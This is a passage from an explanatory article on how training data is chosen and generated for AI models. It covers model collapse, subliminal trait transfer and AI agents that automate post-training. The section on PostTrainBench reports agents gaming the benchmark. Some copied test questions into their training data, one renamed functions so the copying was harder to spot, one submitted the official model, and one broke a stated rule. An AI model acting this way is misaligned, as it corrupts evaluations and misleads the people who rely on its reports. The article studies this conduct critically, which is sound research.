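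The new prompt keeps the original request, so any response that meets the new prompt also meets the old one. This protects against drift from what the person wanted, which is common in rewriting. The method can only make prompts harder, so it doesn't help when every response to a prompt is already bad.

The learner had 1.7 billion parameters, the tutor had 8 billion, and the training set held 4,000 prompts from real conversations. Each score below is the average of five measures from three instruction-following benchmarks.

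| Training prompts | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 |
| Unchanged | 50.5 |
| Made harder once, in advance | 50.2 |
| Rewritten during training (EVA, an earlier method) | 51.0 |
| Requirements added by the tutor | 52.0 |

Making the prompts harder without looking at the learner's responses didn't help, which supports adapting prompts to the learner. The advantage over EVA is about one point. The reported standard errors of 0.2 to 0.4 come from repeating the evaluation, so they don't include variation between training runs.

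### Model collapse

A generator can also lose rare cases that it once produced. Suppose 1% of the traffic scenes it writes include a horse. The chance that a sample of 100 scenes has no horse is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the next generator learns only from a sample without horses and copies its frequencies, it will never write a scene with a horse, and neither will later generators trained the same way on its output.

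Even if one sample includes horses, the next may not. The chance that horses have disappeared rises to about 53% after two rounds and 73% after five. A sample of 10,000 scenes would almost certainly include the 1% category, but it would have the same 37% chance of missing a category that makes up one scene in 10,000.

Researchers call this kind of loss model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made it widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next one on its output, and repeated this. The models got worse at predicting real text, and later ones sometimes produced nonsense. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, the decline was small.

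Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers rarely throw away their old data. In their experiments with text, images and molecules, models got worse when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data.

They also worked out the difference for linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. With replacement, each round adds the same amount of error, so after ten rounds the error is ten times that of the first. With accumulation, round i contributes only about 1/i of the data, and its added error is at most 1/i² of the first round's. The total can never exceed

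1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first round's error.

In the traffic example, keeping the original 100 scenes prevents horses from disappearing from the training data only if at least one of those scenes includes a horse. Even then, horses can become a much smaller share of the data as generated scenes accumulate.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring. It shows that for a class of regression models, even a small fixed share of generated data can stop performance from improving as the dataset grows. This is compatible with the earlier reply, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in the literature and argued that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions,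 such as discarding all real data.

For proposer-solver systems, the more immediate risk is that the proposer's output loses variety. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that long conversations between language models drift towards the same few patterns whatever the starting topic. In a small Stanford student project, described in a *CS224R Final Report*, the proposer ended up writing number puzzles at only one difficulty level, a hard one, and the solver averaged 40.5%, compared with 59.0% for a standard training run. Rewarding variety more strongly and drawing half of each batch from curated puzzles brought the average back up to 58.3%.

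A solver can lose variety too. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a solver that began to give nearly the same answer on every attempt, so it solved each problem either always or never. The proposer received no reward for either kind of problem, so it stopped learning as well.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Even varied and correct data can pass on a trait the developer didn't intend. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

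Harmful traits passed on in the same way. When the first model (the teacher) had been trained to behave badly, the second (the student) gave harmful answers to about 10% of some open-ended questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with obvious negative associations, such as 666. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked solutions to math problems.

Transfer depends mainly on both models starting from the same or very similar parameters. It generally failed when the models came from different families. It also failed when the student only read the numbers in its prompt instead of training on them. The trait transfers because one set of parameters produces both the numbers and the preference for owls, so training the student to write numbers as the teacher does moves its parameters in the direction the teacher's had moved. Cloud and colleagues proved that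 when the models share a starting point, a sufficiently small gradient step of this kind can't push the student away from the teacher's trait.

Later work found the effect to be fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), traced it to a few tokens where a teacher with a different preference would have written something else. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the transfer, and small changes such as rewording the prompts usually stopped it.

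Developers with several versions of one model often fine-tune one version on text from another, which meets the condition for trait transfer. The risk is less clear in R-Zero, where the solver trains on its own answers and the challenger supplies only the questions. Autodata's challenger and learner come from different developers, which should make this kind of transfer unlikely. Reading the generated data may not reveal a problem, so a developer who has to use a related model can test the trained learner for the traits of concern.

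## How much of the data and engineering work can AI agents do?

Besides selecting or generating training cases, someone has to find the data, write the scripts, start the training runs, work out why a run failed and decide what to try next. AI agents can now do much of this work. Autodata's agents already did part of it by directing the models that wrote and tested questions.

### One turn of the loop

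An engineering loop repeats six steps.

1. The agent reads the task's rules and the results of earlier rounds.
2. It forms a hypothesis about what is holding the model back.
3. It changes the data or the training code to test that hypothesis.
4. It trains the model.
5. It evaluates the result.
6. It records what happened and what to try next.

People usually fix the goal, the starting model, the computing budget and the test in advance. They may also fix the training code, so the agent can change only the data.

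*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes one run in detail. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Before this training, Gemma solved none of 20 sample problems. The agent searched the web for programming exercises and wrote a training script with a filter to remove problems that were in the test.

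The agent's first attempt used 203,178 examples and was 38% complete when it hit a time limit after nearly six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a run and then fixed a missing-file error that had kept the trained model from loading. The model then solved 28.7% of the problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained again on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%. Running the agent cost $4.62, not counting the graphics processor.

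Quick tests can show an agent what went wrong in training. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent that tested a newly trained model on 20 graduate-level science questions, and the model scored zero. It had learned to copy the instructions in its prompt instead of answering. The agent changed the format of the training examples, and the final model answered 30% of the full set correctly, while guessing would score 25%.

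### Choosing 10,000 training examples

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose coding agents could choose training data well. An agent could choose at most 10,000 of 665,000 examples for training LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In each of ten rounds, it wrote or revised a selection script, submitted the resulting dataset and saw the trained model's scores on eight tests. The training code and the tests stayed fixed, and an automatic check rejected datasets that contained test questions.

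The table shows the average score over the eight tests. Each agent's score is from its best round, averaged over three sessions. ARDS, ICONS and LESS are published selection methods.

| Method | Examples used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 28.8 |
| Random choice, average of ten runs | 10,000 | 31.9 |
| Random choice, best of ten runs | 10,000 | 32.5 |
| ARDS | 10,000 | 33.2 |
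| ICONS | 10,000 | 33.3 |
| LESS | 10,000 | 33.6 |
| Agent using Kimi K2.5 | 10,000 | 32.8 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-397B | 10,000 | 33.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's agent, using GPT-5.4 | 10,000 | 33.3 |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, using Opus 4.7 | 10,000 | 33.7 |
| Entire pool | 665,000 | 37.1 |

The agents ran the loop reliably. Fewer than ten of the more than 500 rounds crashed for reasons other than outside faults. The agents also used a reasonable amount of computation. Ten agent rounds took about as much as LESS, a method that uses influence scores.

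Counting only the best round favours the agents, because they could see their scores on the same eight tests throughout. Random choice scored 0.6 points higher when Kang and colleagues took the best of ten runs instead of the average. Subtracting 0.6 points from Claude Code's score would leave 33.1, close to the published methods' scores. The results are therefore good evidence that agents can match those methods on this task, but weak evidence that they can beat them.

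Claude Code did better on a second task, filtering image and caption pairs for pre-training. Its filter scored 0.166 on average over 38 tests, compared with 0.147 for the best published filter and 0.125 for a random half of the data.

### How far the agents explored

Kang and colleagues had a language model label what the agent did in each round. Claude Code tried a new kind of method in only 27% of its rounds. In 47%, it made shallow adjustments, such as adding more of whatever had just helped. In one session, the agent balanced the image sources in its first round and spent most of the other nine adjusting the proportions. The score rose from 33.1 to 33.7.

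The researchers then tried giving Claude Code more guidance.

| Guidance | Rounds with a new kind of method | Average best score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 33.7 | 32.5 to 34.0 |
| List of possible strategies | 43% | 33.8 | 33.7 to 34.0 |
| Summaries of research papers | 38% | 33.6 | 33.4 to 33.7 |
| Must justify each change with evidence | 34% | 32.9 | 32.5 to 33.3 |
| Must adapt a published method each round | 67% | 34.0 | 32.6 to 34.9 |

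Optional guidance changed the agent's plans more than its actions. The agent named more sophisticated methods but usually went back to adjusting proportions or filtering by length. When it had to give evidence for every change, its reasoning became better grounded but its scores fell.

The highest score, 34.9, came from requiring the agent to adapt published methods. It chose examples with a high loss, then removed those with the very highest loss because they were probably noise. The resulting model beat models trained on 100,000 examples chosen by ICONS (34.5) and ARDS (34.1). However, this was the best of three sessions, which averaged 34.0. The loss score came from a 2021 paper. The agent combined known ideas well, which is useful engineering but doesn't show that it can invent a new kind of method.

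The agents' average scores kept rising modestly as the researchers extended sessions from 10 to 50 rounds, although more rounds also give an agent more chances to get a lucky score.

### Judging the results on hidden tests

A fairer experiment uses one set of tests to guide the agents and another to judge the final model. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this for four tasks. In the first two, one in mathematics and one in programming, agents chose 384 of 3,840 worked solutions to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model. The other two used reinforcement learning with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and agents designed the reward in one and the order of the problems in the other. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and never saw the final tests or their results.

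The table shows averages over four hidden tests for each task. Three agents planned experiments in parallel. "Solved" is the share of problems the model got right at least once in several attempts, and "accuracy" is the share of all attempts that were right. The baselines were a random choice of solutions, a reward for correct answers only, and a random order.

| Task | Solved, baseline | Solved, agents | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, agents |
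|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing mathematics data | 59.7% | 63.7% | 43.6% | 44.9% |
| Choosing programming data | 32.4% | 35.1% | 24.8% | 27.2% |
| Designing the reward | 12.5% | 15.5% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Ordering the problems | 12.5% | 14.4% | 7.6% | 7.9% |

The agents improved the share of problems solved on every task, but accuracy rose much less and fell slightly for reward design. The paper's largest gain on a single hidden test, 13.3 points, came when only one agent did the planning. That test has 30 problems, so the model solved four more of them at least once in 32 attempts. The baselines are also weak, because an experienced engineer would probably do better than a random choice.

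The records do show agents using what they had learned. In the programming task, one experiment suggested that repetitive solutions were poor training data. In a second, shortening the solutions didn't help, and in a third, a language model's quality ratings carried little information. An agent combined these findings into a rule that replaced repetitive solutions with less repetitive ones of similar length and measured repetition directly instead of using the ratings. With this rule, the share of problems solved on the visible test rose to 48.1%, from 44.9% with the strategy it built on.

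Sharing findings between experiments generally seems to help. On the mathematics data, the full system did better on both visible and hidden tests than a version that developed each strategy without any record of earlier results.

### Gains in one subject and losses in another

Most such experiments give the agent one skill to improve, but a model that people use for many purposes has to keep its other skills too. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming at once. Over five rounds, the agents searched Hugging Face, a site that hosts public datasets, and chose up to 40,000 examples per round. They saw one set of test scores after each round, and the researchers used another set to judge the models.

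The best agent system was Claude Code with Opus 5. The table shows how many percentage points its final models gained or lost on the hidden tests compared with the models it started from.

| Starting model | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Finance | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −6.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −1.8 | +5.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | −4.9 | +0.4 | +13.1 | +2.2 | +12.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | −2.4 | −4.1 | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.2 |

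Overall, scores rose by about 1 point on average, entirely because of Ministral, but mathematics scores fell in all three models. Part of Ministral's improvement in medicine came from answer format, because the untrained model often didn't end its answer with the letter of an option.

The results were better when the researchers took the round with the highest visible score instead of the last one. The average gain was 2.3 points for Claude Code and 0.6 for Codex, while CheetahClaw, an open-source agent using a DeepSeek model, lost 0.3. In seven of the nine pairings of agent and starting model, the best round by visible score came before the last, so developers should keep every saved model. No single round was best in all five subjects, and choosing one model for all of them scored an average of 2.0 points lower per subject than taking each subject's best round.

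The agents also had persistent habits in choosing data. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between two runs as the number of datasets used in both divided by the number used in either. It averaged 0.24 for two runs of the same agent and 0.07 for runs of different agents. Two runs of the same agent overlapped no more when they started from the same model, which suggests that the agent wasn't adapting its choices to the model. Agents added fewer new datasets in later rounds.

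The software around the agent's model also affects the results. With the same DeepSeek model as the agent's model and Qwen3-4B as the starting model, the average gain was 4.3 points using Codex's software, 2.6 using Claude Code's and 0.2 using CheetahClaw's. Each figure comes from one run, so the exact differences are uncertain.

### Whole training projects

Agents have more freedom in PostTrainBench, where they find their own data and choose their own training method. Each agent has ten hours on one GPU to improve a small model's score on one test. Rank and colleagues paired four starting models with seven tests and compared the agents' results with the scores of the official versions of those models, which expert teams had trained with far more computation.

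The highest-scoring agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, scored 23.2% overall, while the official models averaged 51.1%. The starting models averaged 7.5% with no training and 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so the best agent scored only 5.1 points higher than prompting with examples.

| Test | Untrained, examples in prompt | Best agent | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
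| School mathematics | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Programming | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |

Function calling is the only test on which the agent's training worked much better than adding examples to the prompt. On the others, this training probably taught the model mainly to follow instructions and format its answers. Rank and colleagues expect such gains to be fairly easy, but think that approaching the official models' performance will require stronger methods. Nearly all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning, and only Claude models used reinforcement learning.

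Models trained by AI agents sometimes beat the official versions on a narrow task. A model trained by GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version of the same model. Google had trained its version for general use, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent was the better engineer.

These results date from March 2026, and the field is moving quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months earlier, scored only 9.9%. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that several systems have since improved results on the benchmark by giving agents a more structured process. One arranges alternative ways of preparing the data in a tree, and another separates planning, training and evaluation into steps with their own rules.

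Agents have also run larger projects. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had agents at Amazon fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model for a public competition on logic puzzles. Over four rounds, eight agents at a time tried different changes to the same starting setup, which people had built and checked. The model's score on the public leaderboard rose from 0.80 to 0.86, which ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026. The top human entry had 0.87 at the time. The researchers ran only one campaign, so it isn't clear how reliably the system would repeat this result.

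### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Academic experiments use small models and budgets, so they show little about how much agents do inside the companies that build the largest models. The companies' own figures provide some evidence, but outsiders can't check most of them.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged (added to its shared codebase) in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In its poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as without it, and the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

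Anthropic also asks each new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This is strong evidence of progress on tasks with a clear score and a quick test, but the figure measures how fast the code runs, not how fast Anthropic does research.

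Speeding up one part of a project has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose writing and running experiments takes 80% of a project's time, and choosing experiments and checking the results takes 20%. If agents write and run the experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. If that work took no time at all, the project would be only five times faster.

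Checking could also take longer. If engineers merge eight times as much code and spend the same time reviewing it, each line gets an eighth of the review time. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude, and it now also has Claude review every proposed change. In a test on past incidents, Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them.

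A newer measure is meant to cover research as well as code. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, this means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). More than 90% of the work was at or above level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at level 5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal Slack messages and other documents, so they depend on how well those records describe who did what.

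The share rose very fast, though reports differ on the starting point. Mint puts it at under 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. The rise shows that AI is doing more of the work, but not how much faster research is going or whether the results are better.

Anthropic also has some evidence on research quality. Claude agents spent 800 hours working on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a problem in AI safety. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, whereas two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing problems and judging which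 results to trust.

People also see only a small part of what the agents do. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. An automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people, according to Mint.

### When the score stops being a good guide

An agent that repeatedly uses the same test to pick the best version of a model can raise its score without improving the model. Suppose it produces ten versions, each of which would solve half of all possible problems. On a test of 30 problems, the standard error of a score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will score about 14 points above its true level on average. With 1,000 problems, the excess is about 2.4 points.

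Ding and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. Late in the search for mathematics data, the visible score rose from 47.8% to 54.4%, while the hidden score fell from 46.7% to 41.1%. Each score is an average of three runs on 30 problems, so the changes amount to six more correct answers out of 90 on the visible test and five fewer on the hidden one, which is too few to be certain of overfitting. The final hidden score was still above the baseline's 33.3%, so the search had helped overall.

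Amazon's agents ran into the same problem on a larger scale.

| Round | Internal score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents raised the internal score sharply by training the model more on equation puzzles, where it looked weakest, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. In the next round they accepted a lower internal score and looked for changes that would help on the leaderboard, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle. Shi and colleagues present this as a discovery by the agents, but people had already instructed the system to trust the leaderboard over the internal score and to watch the gap between them. The system also checked the leaderboard after every round, so it wasn't a hidden test.

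Agents can also raise a score by breaking the rules. A language model that checked the PostTrainBench runs for violations raised 23 flags across five agents in the later part of the study. One agent loaded all 448 science test questions and repeated them ten times in its training data. Another repeatedly failed to train a working model and submitted the official version instead. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot.

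Agents can also break rules they noted earlier in a long session. Early in one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that the rules prohibited using OpenAI's models to write training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context.

Some violations may have been mistakes, because the function-calling test is available online with its questions labelled as training data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used those questions with three of the four starting models. This casts some doubt on its 89% score on that test, which is valid only if the checker caught every such case.

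The most successful agent, Opus 4.6, also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to exploit the score. That is plausible, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on the benchmark with no flags, so capability can't be the only factor.

Hidden tests help with both overfitting and rule-breaking, as long as they stay hidden. Once an agent or a person uses the results to decide what to try next, the test has become part of the development process, and a new one is needed to judge the system fairly. Tests that use public benchmarks are hard to keep hidden. The agents in ParetoRSI-Gym never received the hidden questions, but several of the questions came from well-known public benchmarks, and the agents could search Hugging Face. The experiment therefore relied on a filter that rejected training data resembling the tests.

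A hidden test of one skill can't reveal damage to another. In the session where Claude Code balanced its image sources, it left text-only conversations out of the first round. It added 500 of them in round 3, saw the score fall and removed them. All eight tests measured the model's ability to work with images, so the agent couldn't tell whether the model was getting worse at ordinary conversation. Tests of other skills can catch such losses if someone thinks to include them, and random audits can help find the rest.

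A model's test scores can differ greatly from how people rate it. In *RSI Arena* (2026), agents turned untrained language models into general assistants, choosing all the data and writing all the training code, and people then used and rated the results. The assistant with the best score on a 2026 mathematics competition came eighth out of ten in people's ratings.

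## What gets under-sampled, and why does it matter for safety?

Training runs have a limited number of steps, so a selector that shows the learner more of one kind of case has to show it less of another. Under-sampling means showing the learner a kind of case less often than its frequency or importance in use warrants. Selectors under-sample for four main reasons.

**Hard cases crowd out ordinary ones.** An easy case has a low loss because the learner has already trained on similar cases. If the selector then stops choosing such cases, training on other cases can make the learner worse at them, as happened to Waymo's planner on easy roads, because the batch has no easy cases to counteract the damage. Repeatedly rescoring the pool brings these cases back when their loss rises, which a selector with fixed scores can't do.

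**Data selection can discard a rare group as noise.** Mislabeled examples and examples from an unfamiliar group can produce the same high loss, so a rule that rejects high-loss examples removes both. Text filters make a similar error when they score an unfamiliar dialect as poor writing.

Pass-rate selectors drop tasks that the learner never solves, even important ones, because a group of failed attempts provides no training signal.

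**The score doesn't measure the harm.** If a coding task's tests check only the program's output, a program that exposes customers' passwords can still pass. Once the learner passes every time, the selector drops the task as mastered, even if the learner's programs still expose passwords.

Random sampling can also miss a rare case, as happens in model collapse, but a new random sample may include it. The four causes above are systematic, so a second selector built the same way would probably omit the same cases.

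### A known failure and an unknown one

Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 recorded cases. The current model fails on 10,000 cases of type A, which its developers know about, and on 1,000 of type B, which nobody has noticed. A selector trained on past failures keeps 100,000 cases, including 80% of type A but only 5% of type B.

| | In the pool | Random choice of 100,000 | Selector's choice of 100,000 |
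|---|---|---|---|
| Type A failures | 10,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Type B failures | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Other cases | 989,000 | 98,900 | 91,950 |

The selector gives the learner eight times as many cases of type A as random choice would, and half as many of type B. For any type of case,

exposure relative to random choice = share of the type that the selector catches / share of the pool that it keeps

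For type B this is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. The selector would have to catch more than 10% of type B to do better than random choice.

A selector that couldn't distinguish type B from ordinary cases would do much less damage. Type A takes up 8,000 places, which leaves 92,000 for the other 990,000 cases, so the selector would pick about 9.3% of type B, or 93 cases. Catching only 5% means the selector rates type B as safer than average. This could happen if type B looks like routine driving, such as a quiet road with a faded stop sign.

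Even this kind of blindness becomes harmful when selection is stricter. If the selector keeps only 10,000 cases and 8,000 of them are type A, 2,000 places remain for the other 990,000 cases. About two type B cases would be selected, compared with ten under random choice.

### How the error feeds back

Developers often train the next selector on labels from the cases the current one selected. When the developers examine their 100,000 cases, they find 8,050 failures, of which 99.4% are type A. A new selector trained on these labels gets better at finding type A but learns little about type B. The developers may not recognise the 50 type B failures as a separate problem.

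The problem gets worse if the developers assume that the cases they left out were safe. The 950 missed type B cases then enter the selector's training data as examples of safe behaviour, outnumbering the type B cases marked as failures by 19 to 1, and the new selector learns to reject type B cases even more often.

Researchers have long known about part of this loop from active learning. *On Initial Pools for Deep Active Learning* (2020) explains that the labelled set looks less like the real distribution as labelling rounds continue. Focusing on high-consequence mistakes doesn't necessarily reduce this bias. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022), a paper on scheduling inspections, warns that choosing which data to label based on risk is more vulnerable to it than traditional active learning.

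The selector may also choose the test set. Suppose it picks 100,000 test cases from a second pool with the same make-up, and training fixes 90% of type A and none of type B.

| | Selected test set | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate before training | 8.05% | 1.10% |
| Failure rate after training | 0.85% | 0.20% |
| Type B's share of the remaining failures | 6% | 50% |

The test correctly shows a large improvement, but it under-represents type B, which now accounts for half of the failures in use. The developers see 800 type A failures and 50 type B failures in the test, so they will probably work on type A again. If the next round fixes 90% of the remaining type A failures, the test's failure rate will fall to 0.13%, and type B will make up 91% of the failures in use.

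The failure rate also doesn't measure how bad each failure is. If each failure of type B does 100 times as much harm as one of type A, the first round of training reduced total harm by only 8%, although the reported failure rate fell by 89%.

### Pruning that sacrifices whole classes

The figures above are invented, but experiments on image classifiers have measured a similar effect. Data pruning scores every training example with a preliminary model and removes the lowest-scoring ones before the final training run. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several pruning methods by their average and worst-class accuracy.

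One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images for which the model's probability of the correct class fluctuates most during the preliminary run. Of the methods tested, it arguably had the best average accuracy with one network on CIFAR-100 and another on ImageNet, but it did very badly on the worst class. It removed more images from the classes that were already difficult for the model, and when it kept only 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed some classes entirely. Those classes weren't rare to begin with, because all the classes in CIFAR-100 are the same size.

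A likely explanation is that the probability hardly fluctuates for images the model never learns or for images it learns at once, so both get a low score. Learnability, p(1−p), has the same weakness.

The table shows average accuracy followed by worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100. Without pruning, the model scored 70.0% on average and 35.8% on its worst class.

| Images kept | 80% | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
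| Random | 68.2% / 33.0% | 64.8% / 30.1% | 59.1% / 24.7% |
| Largest gradients | 69.3% / 39.0% | 58.5% / 31.7% | 40.4% / 12.3% |
| Most often learned and then forgotten | 69.4% / 33.3% | 65.2% / 34.0% | 56.1% / 26.3% |
| Random, with class quotas | 68.0% / 40.3% | 63.7% / 45.3% | 57.2% / 34.3% |

The last row is the remedy that Vysogorets and colleagues propose. It sets a quota for each class according to how often the preliminary model gets that class wrong on held-out images, then picks images at random within the class. If r_k is the model's accuracy on class k, N_k is the size of the class, N is the size of the dataset and d is the share of the dataset to keep, the share to keep from class k is

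d_k = d · (1 − r_k) / Z, where Z = Σ (1 − r_k) · N_k / N

Suppose two classes are the same size, the model correctly classifies 90% of one and 60% of the other, and the developer wants to keep half the data. Z is 0.25, so the method keeps 20% of the easier class and 80% of the harder one. If the formula gives more than 100% for a class, the method keeps all of that class and divides the remaining places among the others.

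Choosing images at random within each class matters too. Filling the same quotas with the images that had the largest gradients gave a worst-class accuracy of 30.1% with half the data, compared with 45.3% for a random choice.

Vysogorets and colleagues explain this with a simplified problem, in which a classifier must separate two equally common classes by a threshold on one measurement. The measurements in one class are spread twice as widely as in the other. The threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide class. Training on twice as many examples of the wide class moves the threshold so that both error rates are 9.1%.

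A pruning method that discards the typical examples near the middle of each class also leaves more of the wide class than of the narrow one. But it hardly moves the threshold, because it keeps the examples near the threshold. Removing examples of the narrow class at random also removes some of those near the threshold.

The size of the gain on CIFAR-100 is uncertain. The researchers used half of the test images to set the quotas, which left 50 per class, so the rise from 35.8% to 45.3% amounts to about five images in the worst class. With half the data, the same method raised worst-class accuracy by only 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The method also requires a class label for each image. In the two-failure example, nobody could set a quota for type B because nobody knew it existed.

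### Does choosing hard cases protect minorities?

The gradient-based method in the table above raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 39.0% when it kept 80% of the images, but lowered it to 12.3% when it kept 30%. The gain at 80% fits a reasonable argument that hard-case mining should help small groups. A model trained mainly on a majority makes more mistakes on the minority, so minority cases have a higher loss and the selector picks them more often.

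*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument on ten datasets. A coreset is a small part of a dataset chosen to stand in for the whole. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. For example, in the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so a model can do well by using the background. It then fails on waterbirds photographed on land, the smallest group in the dataset, with only 56 of about 4,800 images.

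The researchers scored examples in five ways and chose class-balanced coresets from different parts of each ranking. The table shows worst-group accuracy when they ranked the data by how far the model's predicted probabilities were from the correct answer and kept 40% of it.

| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
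| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

Coresets made from the hardest examples gave better worst-group accuracy than random coresets on six of the ten datasets, the same on one and worse on three. Coresets made from the easiest examples did worse than random ones on nine. Easy examples mostly follow the spurious pattern, so a coreset made from them strengthens it.

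The advantage of hard examples depended on how much data the researchers kept. With 10% of the data, hard examples again did better than random choice on six datasets, but the failures were much worse. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 5.0%, compared with 77.9% for random choice. With 5% of the data, hard examples did better on only two datasets and worse on seven. On Waterbirds, hard examples were 16 points ahead of random choice at 40% but 13 points behind at 5%. Keeping 60% of the data gave no clear advantage, as hard examples did better on five datasets and worse on five.

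Training on only the hardest 10% of CivilComments gave an average accuracy of 10%, where guessing would score about 50%. The model must have learned something close to the opposite of the right answers. This could happen if most of the hardest examples are mislabelled or contradict the usual pattern, because the model would then learn those errors and exceptions as the rule.

An experiment by Dharmasiri and colleagues also supports this explanation. They built coresets with the same number of examples from each group, choosing the hardest, the easiest or random examples. On Waterbirds and a set of car pictures, worst-group accuracy was similar or lower with the hardest examples than with the others. A model can therefore do badly on a group that has its full share of the training data, if the examples chosen from that group are unrepresentative. Leaving out the hardest 3% of examples improved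 the results in several cases where choosing the hardest had failed badly.

Some scores don't depend on the model's mistakes, such as how far an image lies from the centre of a cluster of similar images. On realistic datasets, these scores had little connection with group membership, so they were less likely to strengthen a spurious correlation, but they offered little protection against one. Choosing the 40% of images farthest from their cluster's centre did worse than choosing 40% at random on seven of the ten datasets.

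Hard-case selection therefore protects a minority when the model finds it difficult, the labels are reliable and the selection is large enough to include ordinary examples too. The model's errors on the minority also have to be visible. If the selector's training labels count those errors as correct answers, as they might for type B, the minority's cases look easy.

### Groups that people leave out

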